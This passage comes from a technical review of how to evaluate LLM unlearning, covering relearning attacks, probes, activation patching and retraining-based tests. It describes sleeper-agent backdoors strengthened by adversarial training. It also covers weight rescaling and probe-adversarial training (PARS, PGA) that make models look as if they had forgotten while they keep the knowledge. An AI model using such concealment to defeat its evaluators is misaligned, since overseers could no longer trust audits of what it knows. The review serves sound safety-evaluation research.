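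Yang and colleagues then changed the training with SSIUU, a method that adds a penalty to keep negative scores from growing. With this penalty, the easiest way to lower the answer's probability is to reduce support for it. After fine-tuning on 10% of the forgotten questions, the model unlearned with gradient difference answered 48.1% of the other forgotten questions correctly, while the SSIUU model answered 14.8% correctly.

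Before the attack both scored zero, because the test included only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that began guessing at random after the attack would get about a third right. The 48.1% score is above that level, and the 14.8% score is well below it. Fine-tuning on unrelated instructions gave 33.3% and 13.3%, neither of which is clear evidence of recovered knowledge. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, SSIUU's advantage was smaller under the first attack (31.8% against 45.4%) and absent under the second.

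They also measured how often each layer of the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one. A model that didn't know the answer would prefer the right one 50% of the time. After gradient difference, some later layers preferred it only about 20% of the time, which is the same reversed signal as in the toy example. A model that reliably avoids the right answer still has information about it. With SSIUU, the figure stayed near 50%.

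None of these models had been hardened with LAT, TAR or any other method. The study makes it likely that ordinary unlearning suppresses knowledge, but whether adversarial training would reduce the opposition or add to it remains untested.

### Building inhibitors on purpose

If unlearning works by adding an inhibitor that suppresses knowledge, a developer could make a model more resistant by adding several. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They hypothesised that ordinary unlearning creates one shared inhibitor, so that fine-tuning on any part of the forgotten material disables it and brings back the rest.

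The method splits the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With three parts, the first stage unlearns part one while retaining parts two and three. The second stage unlearns parts one and two while retaining part three, and the last unlearns all three. Since the first stage has to leave parts two and three working, the inhibitor it adds must act on part one alone. An attacker who later fine-tunes on part three should disable only the inhibitor that covers all three parts, so part one should stay blocked.

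They tested this on Zephyr-7B with questions from WMDP. The attacker fine-tuned either on questions or on running text about the same facts.

| Attacker fine-tunes on | Accuracy measured on | RMU (questions, text) | Layered RMU (questions, text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part three | Part one | 43%, 50% | 26%, 36% |
| Part one | Part three | 45%, 49% | 50%, 54% |

The layers helped a lot when part three was used to recover part one, at least against fine-tuning on questions. An evaluator who held only part three might have concluded that the model had permanently lost part one. But layered RMU did slightly worse than plain RMU in the other direction, and someone with part one could bring part three back to 54%. The model had become more resistant to fine-tuning while plainly still containing much of the material.

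Running text was also the stronger attack against both versions of RMU, and Qian and colleagues noticed how much stronger only because the layers had made the usual attack fail. Nobody has located the inhibitors in Zephyr-7B, so they remain a proposed explanation of the pattern. Layered unlearning also uses no simulated attacker, but it does show that a procedure designed to suppress knowledge can pass a harder relearning test than one that wasn't.

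### Slowing fine-tuning without touching the knowledge

A model can resist fine-tuning without any change in what it computes. Suppose it stores each weight $W$ as $W=cV$, where $c$ is fixed and only $V$ is trained. With $c=0.1$ and $V$ ten times as large as $W$, every output is the same as before. But the gradient for $V$ is $c$ times the gradient for $W$, and a change in $V$ changes $W$ by only $c$ times as much. At the same learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent therefore changes $W$ by only $c^2$, or one hundredth, as much as before. An evaluator who ran a fixed number of steps would find the model very resistant, but an attacker who noticed the rescaling could convert the weights back.

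*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) develops this point for a general class of changes that leave a model's function intact. Its experiments reparameterised the weights of a model trained on unfiltered data and, with little compute, reproduced the apparent resistance of a model trained on filtered data. The paper also proves that a model can be exactly independent of the target information and still acquire the target behaviour in a single gradient step. The speed of recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model contains the information.

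### What a failed attack is worth after training on it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. For hardening, the argument can be made exact with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{attack fails})}{P(\text{concealed}\mid\text{attack fails})}=\frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{concealed})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack fails}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{attack fails}\mid\text{concealed})}$$

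The last fraction measures how strongly the failed attack supports removal. If an attack always fails after removal but succeeds on 80% of models that merely conceal the knowledge, its failure multiplies the odds of removal by 1/0.2, or 5. If developers then train against this attack until it succeeds on only 5% of the concealing models, its failure multiplies the odds by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and is almost worthless as evidence of removal.

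The hardening may well have made removal more likely, which would make the first fraction on the right larger, but evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. The argument also applies only when an attack fails. If an attack still recovers the knowledge after a developer has trained against it, that success is at least as informative as it would have been without that training. A failed training attack is still evidence of security against people who use that attack.

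Choosing models by how well they withstand an attack has the same effect as training them against it. Suppose that 1% of a method's settings withstand an attack without removing any knowledge. A developer who tries 300 independent settings and keeps the best one has a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting. MUDMAN's evaluation has this weakness. Each automated search ran hundreds of trials, scored each one by performance after a fixed fine-tuning attack, and favoured settings that scored well. The reported results are averages over the last valid trials of these same searches. The comparison between methods is fair because the searches treated them all the same way, but it gives little evidence about whether any of them removed knowledge.

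Holding out test questions doesn't prevent a method from being tuned to one kind of fine-tuning attack. Sondej and Yang developed their method on 20% of the questions and reported results on the other 80%, which protects against tuning to particular questions.

The problem also arises outside hardening. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) points out that some unlearning methods are designed to minimise the scores of membership inference attacks, which test whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers commonly use these scores to judge unlearning. Training a model against a probe similarly makes later probe results harder to interpret.

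Outside teams find less resistance than developers report, as we would expect if developers' own attacks overstate it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result under testing by other teams is several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because one step usually covers a batch of several examples. The review also notes that each adversarial method for tamper resistance trains only against a narrow class of attacks.

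### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

A similar problem arose some years earlier in research on image classifiers. Attackers alter an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and they usually find the alteration by following gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one major conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradients useless to the attacker. Modified attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part, under the conditions that each defence's own paper had set.

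One defence combined adversarial training with an encoding that turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no useful gradient. The classifier was trained against an attack built for this encoding, and under that attack it still classified 80% of images correctly. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy dropped to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50% for alterations of the same size. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier had learned to withstand a weak attack rather than a strong one.

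Athalye and colleagues could not break plain adversarial training, which used a strong attacker taking many gradient steps, and they believe it does not obfuscate gradients. So hardening can produce real robustness when the attack used in training is good enough, though they add that this robustness carries over only to a limited extent when the attacker measures the size of an alteration differently.

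They list several signs that a defence is blocking the search for a weakness instead of removing it, such as a one-step attack beating one that takes many steps, or an attacker without access to the gradients beating one who has it. TAR's exploding loss, which a gentler start to fine-tuning avoided, looks like a similar failure. Another of their checks is that an attacker who can alter an image without limit should always succeed. This check doesn't transfer to unlearning, because unlimited changes to a language model can include adding the answer.

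Athalye and colleagues also recommend a final attack designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. They compare this to evaluating a model on test data. The comparison fits the Goodhart argument, because if the developer changes the defence in response to the attack, the attack has become training data and the next evaluation needs a new attack.

### Backdoors

The best-known case of adversarial training hiding a problem involves backdoored models, which behave normally until their input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agent" models, including one that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor instead of removing it, because the model became better at recognising the real trigger. Prompts that had caused the harmful behaviour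 without the trigger stopped working, so the model looked safer to anyone testing it with such prompts.

This is concealment, much as in the toy example. The training attacks never included the real trigger, and the easiest way to withstand them was to respond to fewer inputs.

Sheshadri and colleagues reply that attacks on activations can get around the problem, since the attacker can produce the harmful behaviour inside the network without knowing the trigger. They took five backdoored models from other researchers and trained them to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. Without LAT, training often left the backdoor working. For one model, the average score with the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after training without LAT and 2.7 after training with it.

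The trigger was unknown during training, so it counts as a held-out attack, and resisting it is better evidence for LAT than resisting LAT's own perturbations would be. Sheshadri and colleagues even suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on the models of Hubinger and colleagues. Their own models also probably still reacted to their triggers to some extent. The model that scored 2.7 with its trigger scored 4.3 without it, and the worst of the others scored 0.0 with its trigger and 3.9 without, though the odd string in the prompt may explain some of the difference.

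Removing a backdoor also differs from unlearning knowledge. To remove a backdoor, training has to break the link between a trigger and a behaviour, but it can leave the model able to produce that behaviour, whereas unlearning has to remove the ability itself.

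## What probes and activation patching find

Besides attacking a model, researchers can look inside it for the target information. They ask the model about a fact it was trained to forget and check whether its activations contain the answer even when its output doesn't. They usually use linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching.

### How each instrument works

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per activation. To build one, a researcher runs the model on questions paired with right and wrong answers, records the activations at one layer, and fits the weights so that a weighted sum separates right from wrong. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. If it still picks the right answers, and the wording doesn't give them away, the information must have come from the model.

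A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its last layer's activations by a fixed output matrix. The logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's activations by the same matrix, so it needs no fitting, and the result shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

To test unlearning with activation patching, researchers run the original and unlearned models on the same text, copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original, and let the original's remaining layers finish the computation. If the right answer stays about as probable as it was without the patch, the unlearned model's activations still contain enough information for those layers to produce it.

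| Instrument | What it needs | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Questions with known answers | The activations carry information about the answer | No weighted sum fitted on these questions, at this layer, predicts the answer |
| Logit lens | Questions only | The answer is there in the form the output matrix uses | The answer is absent or in another form |
| Activation patching | The original model and, to set the scale, one trained without the forget set | The original's later layers can get the answer from these activations | They cannot, because the answer is absent or the activations are damaged |

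These methods examine the weights only indirectly, through the activations computed for a given input. If unlearning breaks an early step in recalling a fact, the later layers may never retrieve it, so the answer is missing from the activations even though the weights still hold it. A positive result therefore shows that at least some of the information remains in the weights, but a negative result, like a failed attack, doesn't show that it is gone.

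### Early results on Harry Potter and RMU

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) tested "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that other researchers had fine-tuned on text with the books' distinctive terms replaced by generic ones. When it continued passages about the books, it showed 77% less familiarity with them than the original model did. Lynch and colleagues also fitted probes at every layer on trivia questions with two possible answers. The probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original when the wrong answer was easy to spot, and slightly worse when it was more plausible.

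These probes detected knowledge that no longer appeared in the model's stories, but that knowledge was not well hidden. When Lynch and colleagues asked the unlearned model the trivia questions directly, it answered nearly as well as the original. Some of the probes' accuracy on the easy questions may also come from how plausible the answers sound in general, not from knowledge of the books. A second kind of probe, which is trained without labels to find a consistent true-or-false direction, gave similar results for both models on easy questions but was unstable across layers.

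RMU produced the opposite pattern. Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Zephyr-7B and reported the result from the best layer. They also averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set questions, then removed that direction from the activations at each layer. The table compares RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and with ordinary training to refuse, none of them hardened. The figures are accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.4%.

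| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Directions removed from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The logit lens found the least knowledge in the RMU model, but the other two tests recovered the most from it. Removing directions doesn't change the weights, and one fixed direction per layer can hardly supply the answers to about 440 extra questions. So the weights must have held nearly all of the knowledge, even though the logit lens showed almost none.

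This is probably because RMU misdirects the activations well before layer 19, which is around where the logit lens starts to give right answers in the original Zephyr-7B. The later layers still work, but they can't retrieve the facts from the misdirected activations. Łucki and colleagues write that unlearning clears knowledge from the activations more effectively than refusal training does, which is true but wrongly suggests that the knowledge is also gone from the weights.

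### Unlearning depth

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn patching into a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased as far as in a model that never had it). They use TOFU's invented authors and train a reference model on everything except the forget set. For each forgotten answer, they patch the reference model's activations into the original at layer $l$ and measure $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$, the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens. They then do the same with the unlearned model to get $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. The score is

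$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\cdot\text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

where the sums cover only layers with $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ above 0.05, and "clip" cuts off ratios below 0 or above 1. The comparison with the reference matters because the original's later layers know the answer themselves and may supply it whatever the researcher patches in early on. At such layers the reference model's activations cause no drop either, so the score leaves them out.

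Patching and the logit lens can disagree, as in the case of a model trained to prefer "I don't know" that had supposedly forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. At layer 11, patching in activations from the reference model lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.838, while activations from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.088, a ratio of 0.105. The logit lens indicated complete erasure at the same layer. Over all layers, the lens gave a score of 0.801 and patching gave 0.209. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations so that the output matrix could no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers still could.

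Lee and colleagues tested the score on models whose training data was known. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all but a tenth of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained on only half of it scored 0.496. The score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it better than 19 other measures did, with the best cut-off at 0.77.

They then scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, made with eight methods. For the configuration of each method that did best on other criteria, the scores were:

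- 0.25 for training the model to answer "I don't know"
- 0.52 for gradient difference
- 0.62 for NPO and 0.74 for SimNPO, a simplified version of it
- 0.67 for RMU
- 0.69 for training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer
- 0.82 for AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers
- 0.87 for UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions

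Only AltPO and UNDIAL pass the cut-off. None of the eight methods trains against an attacker, so these scores describe ordinary unlearning.

Averages can hide large differences between facts. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no fact but has nothing to do with the content of a book title.

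High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A low score means that the original model could recover the answer from the activations, which is good evidence that information remains. But damaged activations also lower the answer's probability, and clipping makes damage look the same as perfect erasure. A method like RMU could benefit from this, since it disrupts activations while leaving most of the weights alone. UNDIAL, which has the highest score, did very badly on tests of whether an outsider can tell that the forget set was in the training data, with results far from the reference model's.

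Lee and colleagues also found that the score changes little when they briefly fine-tune a model on the forget set, and they propose that evaluators could therefore skip relearning tests. This doesn't follow, because the score could stay the same even as the model's answers come back. To replace a relearning test, the score would have to predict which models relearn slowly.

### Fragmentation as a predictor of recovery

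A cheap measurement that predicts the success of attacks would be very useful, and Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose one. They run a model on a question about, say, Harry Potter and on the same question with the name replaced, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. If the model knows the subject, they expect the differences from many questions to point in similar directions. If it doesn't, the differences should scatter, which they call fragmentation. One version of the measure sorts the questions into ten batches, takes the average direction $\hat d_b$ of each, and computes

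$$F=\text{average of }\lVert \hat d_b-\hat d_{b'}\rVert^2\text{ over all pairs of batches}$$

This is 0 if the directions are identical and 2 if they are all at right angles.

In ten models that had not undergone unlearning, Harry Potter questions gave much less scatter than questions about TOFU's invented authors. Ignorance may not explain the whole difference, because TOFU has 20 questions per author. The 100 TOFU questions in this test therefore concerned at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions all came from one fictional world.

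The test after unlearning matters more here. Peleg and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using gradient ascent, RMU and three preference-based methods, none of them hardened. They then compared the measures with the success of four attacks on about 45 models:

| Attack | Strongest link with scatter (rank correlation) | Meaning |
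|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −0.51 | More scatter, less recovery |
| Optimised text strings | +0.45 | More scatter, more recovery |
| Steering the activations | +0.48 | More scatter, more recovery |
| Detecting training data | None that was significant | – |

The three significant results come from different versions of the measure, and the one for optimised strings uses the raw activations without subtracting anything. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The change of sign is a bigger problem, because a developer who sees scattered activations can't tell whether the model has become safer or easier to attack. Peleg and colleagues guess that prompts depend on one coherent direction, while the other two attacks benefit from having many, but they did not test this.

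Some of the attacks were also weak. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model, so the −0.51 is based on small differences between failed attacks. Optimised strings never worked on Llama-3. The study included no fine-tuning attack, although fine-tuning has recovered the most knowledge in other work. The paper describes fragmentation as a highly accurate predictor of some aspects of robustness, but that claim is far too strong for these results.

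### Probes that write out the answer

Li and colleagues offered the near-chance accuracy of linear probes as evidence for RMU. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried a more powerful probe, which generates an answer in words. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output matrix on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%.

They also prove that a clean output is compatible with a great deal of information in the last layer. Suppose the answer $S$ determines how far the activations lie along a direction $v$, at an average position $\mu_S$. Moving along $v$ changes the token scores in proportion to $Wv$, where $W$ is the output matrix. If $Wv$ raises every token's score equally, the probabilities don't change at all, because they depend only on differences between scores. If $Wv$ is equal across tokens to within $\varepsilon$,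 then

$$I(S;\,Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $Z$ is the next token and $C$ is the text so far. The information in the activations has no such upper limit. The theorem shows that a model could hide knowledge in this way, and the probes test whether unlearned models contain knowledge that their outputs don't show.

On TOFU, news articles and WMDP-Bio, the probes generally recovered more from the hidden layers than the models' outputs revealed. On WMDP-Bio, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, but the new probe extracted more hazardous content from models unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned with NPO or SimNPO. The earlier negative result for RMU depended on the type of probe.

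One of the models had been hardened. It combined NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against small changes to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ is its maximum size. As Shankar and colleagues explain, small weight changes like those of a relearning attack can reverse unlearning done with plain NPO, and SAM approximates the worst such change with a linear formula. Asked for the year of an event in a news story the models were trained to forget, the SAM model answered 2001, but a probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The plain NPO model answered 2004, and the probe again gave 2005.

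These results make removal unlikely for the SAM model, but the probe could have learned some of the answers during its own training. In the news test, Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted the seven-billion-parameter model's output matrix, which has about 130 million weights, to only 80 news questions. Questions about the same story, or the same author in TOFU, may share details. Fitting the same probe to a model never trained on the articles would show how well the probe can answer without knowledge of them stored in the model.

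SAM is the only method in these three studies that hardens a model against an attack on its inputs, activations or weights. None of them tested a model trained with LAT or TAR, so they don't show how deeply either method changes the activations.

### PARS: training against the probe

If a probe can find hidden knowledge, a developer can include the probe in training. *Dual-Space Smoothness*, as *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls its general approach, uses a classifier to move harmful activations into a region it labels safe. Reisizadeh and colleagues go further with Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains the model against their answer-writing probes:

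$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\sum_{l\in L_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(l)}\big(\theta,\phi_l^{*}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

At each chosen layer $l \in L_p$, $\phi_l^{*}$ is the probe that best predicts the forget-set text from the current activations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is its prediction error. The developer changes the weights to increase that error, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance with the other goals. This is hardening with a training attack class of probes at a few layers.

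After PARS, the layer-28 probe no longer gave 2005 for the question about the year. But PARS had trained the model to defeat probes of this kind at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30. By the Goodhart argument, the probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was removed.

PARS's training did not include relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a relearning attack by fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on part of the forget set. The table shows overlap with the correct text before and after the attack for models that had unlearned news articles.

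| Method | Continuing the articles | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning better than the other two methods, and SAM made almost no difference. The paper's text reports PARS's advantage over SAM in continuing the articles as 61%, but the scores of 41.3 and 26.8 work out to 35%. Some of the increase after the attack may be new learning, since the attack trained on forget-set text. On TOFU, PARS's advantage disappeared after relearning. Its score rose from 13.0 to 20.4, while plain NPO's rose from 18.6 to 20.4.

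The unlearned models also revealed a lot without fine-tuning. All kept more than half of the original model's score on questions about the news. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question and kept the best, PARS scored 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original. Some of the high-scoring answers may be lucky guesses, but the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that PARS achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU.

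PARS may even have left a new trace. One common test of whether a text was in the training data measures how probable its least likely tokens are, relative to the alternatives. The original model scored −1.8 on the forgotten TOFU text, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. The paper counts lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen the text would hardly score that low, so an outsider might identify the forgotten text by its extreme score.

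### Probe-geometry alignment

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, train against a probe that detects whether the model has memorised a text. They pair texts that a model can recite, such as a standard software licence, with paraphrases that it can't. They fit a linear probe on all the pairs but one and test it on the pair left out. A positive result shows that the activations for memorised texts have something in common, but it doesn't recover any of the texts' content.

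Part of this signal does not come from memory. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the probe's average advantage over a control that compared two paraphrases was 0.323. In an untrained copy with random weights, it was 0.188. The deeper layers are more informative because the advantage persisted there only in the trained model.

The signal is also largely separate from the model's ability to recite. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at layer four, the probe's advantage there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting, and the typical token of a memorised text became at most about 11% less probable. So a developer could remove most of this probe's advantage without removing the memorised text.

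Probe-geometry alignment (PGA) trains the model to remove the difference that the probe uses. Alongside ordinary training on other text, it minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{N|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d^{\top}\big[h_d(m_i)-h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $m_i$ is a memorised text, $c_i$ its paraphrase, $h_d$ the activation at layer $d$, and $\hat w_d$ the probe's direction at that layer. $N$ is the number of pairs, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of trained layers and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The direction moves as the model changes, so the developer refits it every 25 steps.

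PGA did suppress recitation on Pythia-70M. It made the typical memorised token about 26 times less probable, and it raised perplexity on other text, a measure of prediction error, from 191 to 216. A new linear probe at the deepest layer then got every answer wrong. Reversing the probe's answers gives 100% accuracy, but an auditor who expected 50% from guessing might read 0% as total erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

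The reversal may be partly a by-product of the test. PGA pushes the differences between memorised texts and their paraphrases to cancel out. If seven such differences sum to zero, each one points away from the sum of the other six, and a probe fitted on those six will get the seventh wrong. An attacker could exploit this pattern for texts in the training set, but it would come from PGA, not from the original memory. Testing memorised texts that PGA hadn't trained on would show whether this explains the reversal.

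PGA had trained only on the activation at each text's last token, so Rupa and Andy also gave an attacker the average over all tokens and a choice of eight kinds of classifier. The best classifier reached 97.9% accuracy. They then trained a second version of PGA on these averages. A new linear probe's accuracy fell to 54.8% at layer three, but the best non-linear classifier still reached 78.9% there, and accuracy at the deepest layer was 92.9%.

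As with PARS, the method did best against the kind of probe it had trained on. But the samples are too small for firm conclusions about what remained. With only seven texts, a useless probe averages 65.6% if the auditor can reverse its answers. When the auditor picks the best of several layers, the result reaches 92.9% or more in one out of twenty sets of shuffled labels. The 78.9% could therefore easily be noise, and even the 97.9% is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the best of eight classifiers.

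The larger Mistral-7B shows a similar contrast, though with only five pairs of texts. Accuracy fell from at least 98.8% to between 50% and 71.4% at the five layers used in training, but it was still 88.1% at the best of the other layers.

Rupa and Andy tested relearning attacks only on simpler weight edits in a tiny network that had memorised one secret, not on any model trained with PGA. Training on the secret itself brought it back within three steps, but the network could have been learning it anew. Training for 50 steps on other text from the same domain did not bring it back.

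## Retraining on some forgotten facts to recover others

How quickly an unlearned model relearns forgotten facts doesn't clearly show whether it had kept them. It may relearn quickly because the fine-tuning text taught it the facts again, and a hardened model may relearn slowly even if it kept them.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't depend on speed. The attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts (T), and the evaluator then asks about others (V) that T does not reveal. Deeb and Roger call the attack retraining on T (RTT).

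### How RTT works

Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn both dates, and an attacker then fine-tunes it on the Pac-Man date. If the model also gives the right year for the king, that year must have still been in its weights. We would expect this if unlearning had taught the model a general habit of answering such questions badly, because fine-tuning on one date would undo the habit for both. If unlearning had erased the dates, the model would still have to guess the king's after fine-tuning.

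The argument requires the facts to be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them should still be unable to guess the last. Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets with this in mind. In each, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and the evaluator tested it on another 157.

- Years contains events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU contains academic questions, grouped so that the attacker trains on some fields and the test covers an unrelated one.
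- WMDP-Deduped contains questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The original questions often relied on the same facts, so Deeb and Roger filtered them aggressively, from 3,260 down to 785.
- Random Birthdays contains invented people with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but ran RTT and the test in multiple-choice form, on the grounds that unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of asking about it. This creates a complication, because fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can make any model better at them. They therefore gave the original model the same fine-tuning and compared the two:

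$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The recovery rate does not subtract guessing, so low values look higher than they should. If the original model scores 70% after RTT, a model that guesses at random still gets 25% of four-option questions right and has a recovery rate of 36%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 62%, and its margin over guessing would be 81% of the original model's.

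### Facts from pretraining came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong answers to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%. For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues published.

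Facts can survive unlearning even when the model's other abilities are not protected. Deeb and Roger made RMU progressively stronger on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained questions had dropped to 25%, yet accuracy on the forgotten dates after RTT was still high. This matters for hardened models like TAR's, whose low scores on hazardous knowledge come with broad damage, because it shows that a badly damaged model can still hold the facts it was meant to forget.

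The percentages somewhat overstate the attacker's success. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes through T, and kept the best results on V, so some of the score is luck. But they estimate the sampling error at no more than 5.5 points, and picking the best results would not raise scores from the level of guessing to nearly full recovery.

Shared patterns between T and V are a more serious worry. Feng and colleagues found that a model that had never seen TOFU's invented authors got better at questions about them after training on other TOFU questions. Deeb and Roger ran the same kind of check on Random Birthdays, where a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after RTT. That is close to guessing, especially since it is the best result of a search. The check is impossible for the Years dataset with an ordinary language model, because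 its training data will have covered the 20th century. So patterns in the questions could have contributed to the recovery of pretrained facts, though they would have to be remarkably informative to account for most of it.

### Facts from fine-tuning often did not

The results for Random Birthdays were different. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is about the rate to expect from a model that knows none of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

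This is some of the better evidence that unlearning can remove facts, but these facts were added by fine-tuning, and developers mostly want to remove knowledge from pretraining. A benchmark that adds facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be in practice. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind, so the difference could also depend on something specific to birthdays.

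The result also depended on a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT did recover the information. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared.

### A test with facts that were certainly there

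To check that RTT can find concealed facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained them after unlearning. They split the model's layers into two halves and taught it the random birthdays by changing only the first half, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second, so the birthdays were still stored in the first half.

They also made the concealment hard to undo. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to distinguish between people rather than fail at all birthday questions. After unlearning, it answered 35% of the forget-set questions and 82% of the retain-set questions correctly. RTT quickly raised the forget-set score to 83%, about the same as for the retain set.

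This makes the low recovery rates on Random Birthdays more convincing, because it shows that RTT can find facts of the same kind when they are present. But Deeb and Roger needed many attempts to create this model that hides its knowledge, and they caution that it may not resemble concealment that arises naturally.

Deeb and Roger also tested representation noising, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They split the method's training data into parts with little in common and tried an unusually large number of learning rates and training lengths. RTT then reached about the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original model. If they had tried fewer settings, the defence might have looked effective.

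### Facts concealed one at a time

RTT works by undoing something that T and V have in common, so it could miss facts blocked in separate parts of the network, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. In that case, removing the block on Pac-Man's date would leave the block on the king's date in place.

Layered Unlearning illustrates this gap, because how much an attacker could recover depended on which part of the forgotten material the attacker had. An ordinary RTT test would probably still detect the hidden knowledge in this case, since a random split puts some of every part into T. It would miss the knowledge if a method concealed every fact separately, however the evaluator split the facts.

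RTT also applies only to facts. An evaluator can divide a list of dates into independent halves, but not a skill such as programming, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others.

### Recovery from harmless text

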